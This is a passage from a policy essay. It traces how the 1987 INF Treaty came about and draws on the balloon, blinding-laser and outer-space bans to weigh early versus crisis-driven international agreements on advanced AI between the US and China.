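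Washington moved away from zero in March 1983, when it offered to accept any equal number of warheads up to the 572 it planned to deploy. By that autumn, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, had offered to keep 420 SS-20 warheads in Europe, to match the British and French, if the United States deployed nothing. Washington had also proposed 420, but for each superpower. The two governments still disagreed over whether there should be any new American missiles in Europe. The missiles began to arrive in November, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on the 23rd.

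### From the walkout to the signing

A year later, Moscow agreed to return to the talks while the ailing Konstantin Chernenko was still in charge. They resumed on 12 March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev took over. The talks now included missile defence because Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on destroying missiles from space, in 1983. The Soviet side made an INF treaty conditional on limits to SDI, dropped the condition in November 1985, and brought it back at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

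In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, starting with cuts that included intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Weinberger and Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, called the proposal largely propaganda, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2016), an American research group. But Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

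The Soviet plan had much the same history as the zero option. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, prepared it with a few colleagues who thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse. If they accepted, he reasoned, the Soviet Union would benefit from its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and by adopting a proposal from his own generals, he made it harder for them to oppose deep cuts.

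By the autumn of 1986 the Soviet Union had stopped demanding limits on British and French weapons. At Reykjavik Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle that each side would keep 100 intermediate-range warheads, none of them in Europe. The summit then broke down because Gorbachev wanted SDI research confined to laboratories and Reagan refused.

On 25 February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him in a memorandum to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI. Yakovlev's reasons were mostly about American politics. The Republican right was strong and an election was coming, so he argued that Gorbachev needed a deal on these missiles first if he wanted a treaty on strategic weapons while Reagan was still in office. The Politburo agreed the next day, and Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

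At a meeting in April, Gorbachev agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile that the army had tested only to 400 kilometres, although the treaty's lower limit was 500. Akhromeyev would normally have attended such a meeting, but Gorbachev invited him only for the part after the concession. The Soviet military disliked the decision, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". In May an amateur West German pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed next to Red Square, which gave Gorbachev a reason to replace Sokolov.

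The Oka concession was smaller than it looked. Savranskaya and Blanton found a Soviet paper from that October that put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans.

On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to eliminate intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles worldwide. Chancellor Helmut Kohl removed another obstacle in August by promising to scrap West Germany's own 72 Pershing IA missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

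### What the treaty required

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

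The weapons covered by the 1987 treaty made up only 3 or 4% of the world's nuclear arsenals. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and each side could remove and keep the nuclear devices from its warheads.

Each government gave the other detailed data on its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors could check the data, watch the destruction, and visit listed sites at a few hours' notice and look inside anything big enough to hide a banned missile, stage or launcher. They also kept a permanent watch outside one factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Soviet Union had proposed the monitoring at Votkinsk because the plant assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the SS-20. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of SS-25 garages and bring the missiles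 out into view of satellites.

### Why Moscow changed its answer

The United States had first made its offer in 1981, so the timing of the treaty depended mainly on when Soviet leaders would accept something like it. But American agreement was not guaranteed. Kissinger lobbied Reagan against the zero option in 1987, and the conservative magazine National Review called the treaty "Reagan's Suicide Pact" on its cover. The British foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, also had private reservations, but told his German counterpart that NATO could not reject its own declared aim. Some officials had made the offer hoping it would be refused, but it had become very hard to withdraw. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988.

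### Pressure from NATO's missiles

According to the bargaining-chip argument, the American missiles forced Soviet leaders to accept the zero option. The timing is consistent with this, since they refused it before the missiles arrived and accepted it some time afterwards.

Some invented numbers show why it was reasonable for Soviet leaders to refuse the zero option at first. Suppose that keeping the SS-20s was worth 6 to them and being free of the American missiles was worth 10. If they thought in 1981 that European protesters had an even chance of stopping the deployment, accepting would bring an expected gain of only 5, less than the 6 they would give up. Once they put the chance of deployment above 60%, they should have accepted.

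There is good evidence that the Pershing II mattered. Shortly before Reykjavik, Gorbachev described it to colleagues as "a gun pressed to our temple". Savranskaya and Blanton write that the Soviet military, despite its anger over the Oka, supported the treaty because the treaty removed the Pershing IIs. The missile may therefore have both given Gorbachev a reason to negotiate and helped him win over his generals.

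However, on those numbers Moscow should have accepted in late 1983 or 1984, when deployment was certain. Instead it walked out of the talks, moved shorter-range missiles into Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and the following year began work on more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year of the programme. Soviet leaders might still have hoped that Western voters would get the missiles removed, since none were operational in Belgium or the Netherlands at the end of 1984. The missiles did not stop Moscow from returning to talks under Chernenko, but it had a second reason to return, to restrain SDI.

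The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency mainly credited American persistence and allied solidarity for the treaty. It was writing for senators about to consider the treaty and naturally put American policy in a good light. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" by making Moscow less willing to compromise. Fischer similarly argues that the American build-up and SDI strengthened Soviet opponents of arms cuts and delayed the treaty.

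SDI does not look like a successful bargaining chip in this case. Gorbachev tried for most of two years to trade missile cuts for limits on it, and the INF deal came only when he dropped that demand. Soviet scientists had told him that the system was unlikely to work and would be cheap to overcome. He urged the Politburo to "stop being afraid of SDI" in March 1986, but he kept insisting on limits for almost another year.

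The Soviet missiles in Asia also fit the pressure explanation poorly. The United States had no intermediate-range missiles there, and its negotiator Maynard Glitman admitted in another ADST interview that a deployment was unlikely. Gorbachev still gave up the 100 warheads that the Reykjavik terms would have let him keep in Asia. Glitman thought he did so because he wanted better relations with Asian countries, and Gorbachev announced the decision in an Indonesian newspaper. But in return the United States gave up its right to 100 warheads, which it had wanted to be free to place in Alaska.

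### The cost of the arms race

Gorbachev believed the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy and endangering everyone. In January 1986 his aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs", since the country could not revive under such a burden.

The INF Treaty did little to lighten that burden. It covered a small share of the arsenal, most of the missiles were already built, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Any large saving would have to come from later treaties. Yakovlev justified the separate deal as a way to reach the strategic cuts that Gorbachev wanted more.

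Neither Soviet military spending nor the danger of war seems to have risen sharply before 1987, although one of them should have if agreement comes when the burdens and risks of inaction grow too great. By 1982 the CIA had concluded that the growth of Soviet military spending had peaked in the mid-1970s. The danger of war was probably greatest in the autumn of 1983, when the talks collapsed, and it was lower by 1987. Only the arrival of the Pershing II clearly made having no treaty worse, and that happened four years before the signing.

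The explanation works better if it rests on how leaders themselves saw the costs. General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that a nuclear war in Europe would wreck Soviet plans for a conventional advance. Official doctrine called for troops to advance 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 would be impossible and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine still required victory in any war, so planners could not openly conclude that a nuclear war was unwinnable. Evidence that the existing course was dangerous was therefore available for well over a decade before a Soviet leader acted on it. This supports Zartman's claim that a stalemate matters only once leaders recognise it, but it also means that the change of leader explains most of the treaty's timing.

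### Soviet secrecy

If Soviet secrecy was the main obstacle, a treaty should have followed soon after Moscow became willing to accept inspectors, and the dates fit this well. Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection in principle at Reykjavik, and in late March 1987 the Soviet Union proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than Washington wanted.

The change was less complete at the negotiating table. The American delegation complained that its Soviet counterparts could not explain important parts of their own proposals. The Soviet negotiators at first resisted short-notice visits and expected inspectors only to count the missiles they were shown. They conceded both points later in the year.

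By then the United States also faced the transparency-security trade-off. It had originally asked to inspect suspicious sites anywhere in either country. Once this could really have brought Soviet inspectors to sensitive American facilities and private property, it decided that inspecting listed sites was enough.

The total ban also made it easier to do without the wider inspections. Glitman explained that under a complete ban, a single missile would prove a violation, whereas if each side could keep 100, inspectors would have to make sure that the next one they saw was not the 101st.

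When the talks failed in 1983, negotiators were divided over whether the United States could deploy missiles at all, and over British and French forces. These disputes would have remained even if the Soviet Union had offered full inspection that November, so secrecy does not explain the failure. Inspection was probably necessary for the treaty, because neither the administration nor the Senate is likely to have accepted one without it. But the main Soviet concession on inspection came a month after Gorbachev decided to seek a separate deal, so it looks more like a result of that decision than its cause.

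### New leaders and mutual doubt

Vaynman argues that the treaty probably became possible because each side was unsure of the other's intentions. At a meeting with Reagan on 10 September 1987, his advisers argued over how much verification to demand because they disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. A Soviet paper by Kataev from December 1986 described Reagan as in serious trouble at home. His party had just lost the midterm elections, and the public had learned that his administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders wondered whether the United States might now be serious about limits, although she notes that precise accounts are scarce.

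The Miami meeting is good evidence of doubt, but it came seven weeks after Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate both classes of missile. So the meeting helps explain the strict inspections more than the decision to have a treaty.

Yakovlev's memorandum bears more directly on the decision, and it connects American politics to the Soviet change of course. But he wanted to settle with Reagan because a deal might be harder to get after the election. Even a Soviet government that was sure what Reagan wanted could have reasoned the same way.

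Reagan's political weakness probably also made him more eager for a treaty. In December 1986 he noted in his diary that 60% of Americans did not think he was telling the truth. Granieri argues that he badly needed a success and that Gorbachev provided one. Reagan had already wanted to eliminate these missiles for five years, so the scandal may have increased his urgency but can hardly have created his interest.

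Savranskaya and Blanton, like Gassert and colleagues, give more weight to growing trust between the two leaders. This view is closer to Vaynman's than it sounds, because a government that once thought the other side was almost certain to cheat, and now sees an even chance, has become both less certain and more trusting. The accounts would differ only if one side had come to expect the other to comply, and nobody recorded how likely either side thought cheating was.

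Gorbachev's arrival explains much more about the treaty than mutual doubt alone does. His goals differed from his predecessors', and he promoted people who agreed with him and overruled the army. But his arrival does not explain why agreement took until 1987. For almost two years he insisted on a package that Reagan would not accept, and the treaty followed within ten months of his dropping it.

### What one case can settle

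The years from 1981 to 1987 fall into four periods:

| Period | American missiles in Europe | Gorbachev in power | Soviet position on inspectors | Soviet conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 to November 1983 | No | No | Not yet the main issue | No American missiles; British and French forces count | Talks fail |
| November 1983 to March 1985 | Yes | No | No talks | American missiles must go before talks resume; dropped in late 1984 | No treaty |
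| March 1985 to February 1987 | Yes | Yes | Accepted in principle from October 1986 | Limits on British and French forces until autumn 1986; limits on SDI for much of the period | No treaty |
| March to December 1987 | Yes | Yes | Accepted in detail | Neither | Treaty |

Neither the American missiles nor a new Soviet leader was enough to produce a treaty alone. The missiles were in place for more than a year before Gorbachev took office, and Moscow offered nothing new in that time. A willingness to admit inspectors would not have saved the talks in 1983 either.

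The case cannot show whether Gorbachev would have given up the SS-20s without the Pershing II, because he never governed without American missiles in Europe. He might have, since he wanted deep nuclear cuts anyway and made a concession in Asia. But his remark about the gun suggests the missiles made him more eager for cuts, and his generals might have resisted harder without them. The case also cannot show whether Andropov or Chernenko would eventually have given in, since both were ill and neither governed for long after the deployment began.

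Most plausibly, the American missiles made the zero option worth accepting, Gorbachev was willing to accept it, and his decision to stop bargaining over SDI determined when the treaty was signed. In terms of the cost threshold, the missiles made inaction worse for Moscow, and Gorbachev then found a deal easier to accept than earlier leaders had because he cared less about secrecy and numerical equality.

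In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of developing a missile that the treaty banned. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. By then both countries also felt constrained by limits that did not apply to China, which was building missiles of the same kind. The United States had given up little in 1987, but the treaty now kept it from deploying weapons it wanted in Asia. The SS-20s and Pershings were gone from Europe, so they no longer gave either side a reason to fear losing the treaty.

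## Whether to seek agreement early or wait for visible harm

The INF Treaty came after years of fear and expense, and it dealt with missiles that were already in service. Many people who want limits on new technologies hope for an early agreement, which governments reach before a technology is widely deployed or has caused serious harm. Others think governments will accept only a crisis-driven agreement, made in response to harm or a near disaster. The choice matters for advanced AI because much of the harm people fear from it has not happened yet.

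### Reasons to act early

A weapon that nobody has built has few defenders. Once it is in service, officers plan around it, factories depend on it and legislators protect the jobs it provides. Gorbachev, for example, had to overrule his army to give up the Oka missile.

Early on, governments may also not know who will gain from a new weapon. Suppose that whichever of two rivals gets ahead would gain 20 a year, the other would lose 20, and each would lose another 4 a year to the race itself. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, each expects to lose 4 a year by racing, so both prefer a ban. A government that puts its chance above 60% expects to gain by racing and will refuse a ban. At 80%, for example, it expects to gain 8 a year. But governments that don't know who will win may still be overconfident. If each rival puts its own chance at 65%, both will refuse, although their estimates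 cannot both be right.

Finally, some harms cannot be undone, and an agreement reached after such a harm comes too late. Chesterman and Hall, who both served on the United Nations' AI advisory body, make a similar argument about AI in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published in July 2026 as governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They argue that building guardrails before a disaster is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage, and that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate or hire regulators.

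They propose an international AI agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for safety testing and share information about risks. Willing states would start it without waiting for the United States and China, whose participation would be essential only in the long run.

Prevention may well leave the world as a whole better off, but each government has to bear the burden now to avoid a harm that may come later or fall on someone else. The proposed agency avoids much of this problem because it would not license every model or require anyone to give up a capability. That makes it easier to set up, but it would be closer to preparing for arms control than to arms control itself.

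### The balloon ban of 1899

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The Wright brothers first flew in 1903, four years after the ban, so it looks like a model early agreement.

In *Aerial Bombardment*, Royse (1928) concluded from the conference records that the delegates accepted the ban because balloons were useless as bombers. A free balloon goes where the wind takes it, and when Austria tried to bomb Venice with small balloons in 1849, the wind carried them back over the Austrian lines.

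The delegates knew this might change. Count Zeppelin and others were already designing steerable airships, and the French military delegate said that better balloons might become "a practical and lawful means of waging war". He and several colleagues therefore insisted on the time limit.

The ban expired in September 1905. When Belgium proposed renewing it in 1907, thirty governments voted in favour and nine abstained, according to the United Press Association's *The Peace Convention*. Five voted against, including France and Russia, although Russia had proposed the original ban. The conference adopted a new declaration anyway, but *The Laws of Armed Conflicts* (Schindler and Toman, 1988) records that Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. It applied only to wars in which every participant was a party to it. Italian airmen dropped bombs on Libya in 1911. The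 declaration was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it is formally still in force.

Uncertainty about who will gain can therefore make an early ban either easier or harder to agree on. The delegates of 1899 did not know how useful aircraft would be, so they kept the option of using them later. The rivals in the example above can choose only between a race and a permanent ban, but real governments can also agree to a ban that lasts a few years. They are likely to prefer that if they think they might end up ahead.

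Some governments can also guess early that a new weapon will hurt them. According to the introduction to Royse's book, the British prime minister, William Pitt, paid the American inventor Robert Fulton in 1804 to develop submarine warfare. Admiral St Vincent called Pitt "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a kind of war that could take away Britain's command of the sea. Britain may have had a similar reason to ratify the 1907 declaration, since aircraft could cross the water that protected the country.

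Royse concluded in 1928 that no state in modern history had willingly given up an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. The superpowers have since destroyed thousands of effective missiles by agreement, because each thought the exchange worthwhile. Royse's rule therefore holds only if it means that states do not sign treaties they expect to make them worse off.

### Blinding lasers in 1995

The protocol against blinding lasers has lasted much better. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) calls it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for the ban.

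Seeking agreement early was at first a handicap. When Sweden and Switzerland proposed in 1986 that states declare it illegal to use lasers against people, a few governments that wanted such weapons objected. Most others showed no interest because they thought the weapons were "science-fiction". Sweden tried again at the United Nations in 1988 and failed. A legal memorandum in the ICRC's casebook took this record as a sign that no ban or regulation had international support, but states adopted one in 1995.

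The ICRC used the interval to collect evidence. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts, who studied whether armies would get blinding lasers, how the beams injure the eye, and how blindness compares with other battlefield wounds. They made that comparison because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed.

In 1995 the danger became visible, although no harm had yet occurred. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, marketed a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that governments that had thought such weapons were far off stopped being indifferent because of these products.

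At a preparatory meeting in January, the United States was the only country to oppose having a protocol at all. In May Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, published a report on American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to support a ban. The Pentagon did so on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna. Delegates adopted the protocol on 13 October.

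The ban was also narrow, so armies could go on using lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. According to a memo published by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2014), this limit reassured many of the major military powers. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures, so the protocol covers only use and transfer. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban had made a similar choice when they left out underground tests.

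Most governments had come to Vienna to tighten the rules on landmines, which were already in wide use and killing civilians. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that the conference completed only its work on lasers. The complete ban on anti-personnel mines followed two years later, without the United States, Russia or China.

This contrast supports the argument about entrenched interests. Visible harm brought a stricter treaty on mines, and early action brought a treaty on lasers that the major powers would accept. But timing was not the only difference, because armies valued mines far more than blinding lasers.

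Human Rights Watch presents the laser protocol as a precedent for banning fully autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without human control. The analogy is weak in one respect, because negotiators could separate blinding lasers from the lasers that armies wanted to keep, but the software that lets a drone navigate by itself may also help it attack by itself.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

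The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Neither superpower had put one there, and ground-based missiles could hit the same targets more accurately and at less cost. The ban also needed no verification provisions.

Some harm had already occurred. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Earth, and the radiation disabled several satellites. But the damage was far from a crisis that forced governments to act.

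The treaty allowed spy satellites and missiles that only pass through space. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit for less than one full circuit, and American officials decided that this did not violate the treaty.

Governments gave up little when they signed each of the three bans. The bans on blinding lasers and orbiting bombs survived at least partly because those weapons remained unattractive, while the balloon ban failed because aircraft became valuable. An early agreement is therefore easiest to reach when a technology looks useless, but it is likely to last only if the technology remains unattractive or governments come to value the limits for other reasons.

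AI looks more like aircraft than like blinding lasers because its economic and military uses overlap. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) identifies this overlap as the most important barrier to agreement, because a country that limited military AI would have to limit economic AI too and lose a lot of productivity. A ban on one narrow use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, would avoid most of that loss.

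### A treaty without the major powers

Wan and colleagues believe that time to limit military AI is running out. In their view, the best moment comes when the risks are visible enough to motivate governments but armed forces do not yet depend on autonomous systems. They think humanity may be approaching that moment, and they want willing states to act without waiting for the major powers.

Their model is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. It began in 2007, after years of deadlock in UN talks where any country could block a decision. The governments that joined began by committing to a shared goal and a two-year deadline. They allowed voting, so no country had a veto, and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 states in the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have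 used cluster munitions in their war.

Wan and colleagues argue that the convention still matters because using the weapons now damages a state's reputation. That may be true, but the damage has not been enough to stop armies from using them in a major war. Lithuania, which borders Russian territory, left the convention in March 2025.

The Oslo Process is also an odd precedent for early action, because cluster munitions had been killing civilians for decades when it began. It shows that a coalition can avoid a veto, whether or not it acts early. Military AI may also have passed the earliest stage. Wan and colleagues begin with an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. The article attributes the strike to an AI targeting system that used old data and still classified the school as a military site.

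Leaving out the major powers makes a treaty much easier to reach, because they are the most reluctant to sign, but the treaty then removes less of the danger. This trade-off is worthwhile if many countries cause the danger, or if countries outside the treaty can be shamed into restraint. Such a treaty would do little about an arms race between two countries that have not signed.

### The case that only a crisis will do

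Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that preventive agreements on AI are nearly impossible. He thinks no major AI power has a reason to offer terms the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own companies and needs little from other countries on AI. Both it and China also have commercial and military secrets to protect. Smaller powers lack both the leverage and the expertise to push the two into a deal.

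Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites a Biden administration plan that sorted countries into three groups by how freely they could buy advanced American chips. It placed India in the second group and split the European Union between groups. Foreign ministries did not bargain hard over the plan, as he argues they would have if they had understood what was at stake.

Their views will also change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The European Union began its AI Act as a technical law on consumer products. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government reopened bargains that officials had struck, and the law almost failed. Leicht expects the same in any treaty that takes years to negotiate. But the EU did finish the law in 2024, so the example shows that early bargains are fragile but can survive.

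Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House paper that compared the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19. They write that rapid progress may become politically feasible only "when the costs of inaction become too great". They think better summits or clearer principles won't break the deadlock, because companies have too much influence and regulators have too little money and expertise.

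Both works warn that crises can produce bad agreements. Leicht compares crisis diplomacy to the Treaty of Versailles, where leaders under pressure to punish Germany sidelined their experts. Historians disagree about how far the treaty caused the disasters that followed, but few would hold it up as a model. Wilkinson and colleagues write that crises have not reliably produced good rules, and that governments that wait without preparing may get badly designed ones. After the financial crisis, many poorer countries had little say in rules they then had to live with. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best".

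Leicht's category of reactive agreements is very broad. It includes the Washington Naval Treaty because the naval race had become expensive, even though no disaster preceded the treaty. It also includes the 2015 Iran deal, since the danger of nuclear weapons was already well known, although Iran had not built one. By that standard, a treaty banning an AI system that nobody has built could also count as reactive if leaders already understood the danger.

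He has good evidence that governments need a strong incentive, but the incentive does not have to be visible harm. Governments changed their minds about blinding lasers because of the sales leaflets, when the lasers had injured nobody in battle. The INF Treaty followed a change of leader more closely than it followed any crisis.

### Windows that open late, close early or never open

Waiting can make agreement harder even if leaders become more worried, because the technology may become more valuable in the meantime. The table uses invented numbers to show how the more reluctant of two governments might see a proposed ban over five periods. The perceived danger that the ban would remove rises in the same way in every case. The last three columns show different ways in which the government's loss from giving up the technology might rise.

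| Period | Danger the ban would remove | Cost of giving it up: rises slowly | Cost: starts low, then soars | Cost: always high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 22 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| **Ban acceptable in** | | **Periods 4 and 5** | **Periods 1 and 2** | **No period** |

If the sacrifice a ban requires of states grows slowly, people who seek a ban in period 1 will fail and those who wait will succeed. If the sacrifice grows quickly, those who wait will miss the only opportunity. If it is always large, neither approach works, and negotiators need a narrower ban that requires less sacrifice. A government in period 1 cannot easily tell which case it faces, because the sacrifice at that stage is fairly similar across them.

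Governments often had a long time to act on past weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that large-scale chemical warfare began in 1915, but the Geneva Protocol did not ban the use of chemical weapons until 1925, and a full ban followed only in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima. For transformative AI, the paper assumes that rules must be in place before deployment, so governments can act only between the first credible evidence of a dangerous capability and its use. It conjectures that this period will be shorter than the historical ones, but acknowledges that expert forecasts do not settle whether it will be. For blinding lasers, governments had about six months between the arms fair and the protocol, which was enough only because the ICRC and Sweden had already worked on the problem for years.

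Waiting is also dangerous if the first visible harm might be irreversible. Suppose the harm grows slowly, so that a ban becomes acceptable only in the fourth period. If each of the first three periods carries a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster before the ban is 14%. At 10% a period, it is 27%.

Governments can also combine the two approaches. Suppose that a crisis is bound to come, that one in four such crises would be irreversible, and that a recoverable one leads to agreement 40% of the time. Waiting alone then works 30% of the time. If an early attempt has a 10% chance of success, and failure does no damage, governments that try early and wait for the crisis if that fails succeed 37% of the time.

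On these numbers, an early attempt is a mistake only if its failure would cut the later chance of agreement from 30% to below about 22%. That could happen if public refusals become settled policy, or if governments sign something weak and lose interest. Leicht's practical objection is that people who draft ambitious preventive treaties could be doing more useful work.

### Preparing before governments are willing

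Chesterman and Hall, Leicht, and Wilkinson et al. all want work to begin now. Leicht and Wilkinson et al. think governments will have little time once a crisis makes them willing to agree. If that willingness has a 50% chance of fading each year, negotiations that take three years have a one-in-eight chance of finishing in time. If earlier work cuts them to one year, the chance rises to one in two.

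Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance. Their example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They write that a full American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it, and that this sped up the final agreement.

The case supports drafting an agreement but doesn't support waiting for a crisis, since no sudden disaster preceded the amendment. But amending the treaty was easier than arms control because the treaty already had working institutions, manufacturers had substitutes for many uses, and no country needed the gases to defend itself against a rival.

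The 1980s experiments in monitoring nuclear tests are closer to arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it remained unratified, and American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. In August and September 1988 each government let the other measure one of its explosions at the test site. They signed new verification terms in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

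The measurements helped answer a specific objection that had delayed the treaty for years. But the two governments agreed to the 1988 experiment only after relations had improved, so the experiment was partly a result of that improvement. The private project of 1986 is better evidence for preparing early, because it began while American officials still opposed a wider test ban.

Experts can also start talking to each other before governments are willing to negotiate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It urges AI researchers to develop ways to verify limits and to learn how arms control specialists think. Wilkinson and colleagues mention a similar series of meetings on AI safety, which began in 2023 and includes scientists from the United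 States and China. But experts can also make agreement harder, as American scientists did in 1959 with their mistake about Soviet earthquakes.

Zartman calls this kind of work positioning. He advises mediators to keep a channel open, make sure that each side will answer a concession with one of its own, and build support for a settlement within each country. He draws much of his list from Crocker's experience in southern Africa and refers readers to Haass, who also advised aiming for modest steps while a conflict is unripe. Support at home is especially important in arms control. Carter completed the SALT II treaty but lacked the votes to ratify it.

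The evidence that preparation helps comes mostly from agreements that succeeded, including the ten treaties Bennett chose to study. Preparation has also preceded failures. Negotiators already had a draft protocol on biological weapons when the 2001 anthrax attacks occurred, and the United States still opposed it. Scientists had worked for decades on ways to monitor a complete nuclear test ban, but that treaty is still not in force. Preparation probably helps governments act quickly once they are willing, but it does much less to make them willing.

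### How drafts go out of date

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to settle a draft's scope, main obligations and general approach to enforcement before a crisis, and to leave the rest as modules they can adapt when one comes. Leicht prefers a looser collection of narrow measures that leaders could choose from at short notice. He worries that current proposals assume that politics will stay as it is today and that there will be a long time to build institutions.

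The laser protocol suggests that evidence gathered early stays useful longer than treaty wording drafted early. Diplomats rewrote one of the protocol's main articles in the last days of the talks, partly in an informal late-evening session, and the result had some of the faults that people expect of crisis diplomacy. The protocol defines blindness by a standard eye-chart measure, although a leading specialist had told delegates that this was unsuitable for laser injuries. Negotiators also dropped a proposed clause on resolving disputes, mainly for lack of time. The medical findings from the expert meetings were still sound, however, and the ICRC had used them for years to persuade governments.

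Drafts on AI are likely to age faster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a scenario, which it does not present as a recommendation, in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. More states join later, as the measures grow stricter. That sequence could still work after a good deal of technical change, but a limit expressed in computing power would become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less.

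Regular reviews would keep such a limit up to date. They would also give any country that had pulled ahead a chance to refuse renewal, as most of the great powers did when the balloon ban came up again in 1907.

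## Whether the conditions for an agreement on advanced AI exist in 2026

The United States and China develop most of the world's most capable AI systems, so an agreement on advanced AI depends mainly on them. They could make three kinds of agreement. The least demanding is a promise that humans, not AI, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons or take other major military action. A more demanding one would commit them to warn each other about AI accidents and adopt similar safety rules for their companies. The most demanding would limit the development of the most capable systems.

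The cost threshold shows why a government might accept one of these deals and refuse another. If a deal saves no money, a government should sign it when the yearly chance of a disaster is above *K* / (*rD*), where *K* is the deal's yearly cost, *r* is the share of the danger it removes, and *D* is the cost of the disaster.

| Agreement | Yearly cost of the deal | Share of the danger it removes | The state accepts if the yearly chance of disaster is above |
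|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | 0.1 | 1% | 1% |
| Incident channel and shared safety rules | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Limits on the most capable systems | 60 | 60% | 10% |

A government that puts the chance of disaster at 5% a year would sign the first two and refuse the third, even though the third would remove sixty times as much danger as the first. The figures are invented, but the order is plausible. Neither government is known to want AI to launch its missiles, while a limit on the best systems could deprive either of them of economic growth and a military lead.

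### How each government sees the danger

President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and said the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fear of Chinese AI makes limits less attractive, because they would shrink that lead.

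The American public may be more open to limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) judges from the available data that public support for limiting AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain. But people who support limits in general may still oppose a deal with China or vote on other issues.

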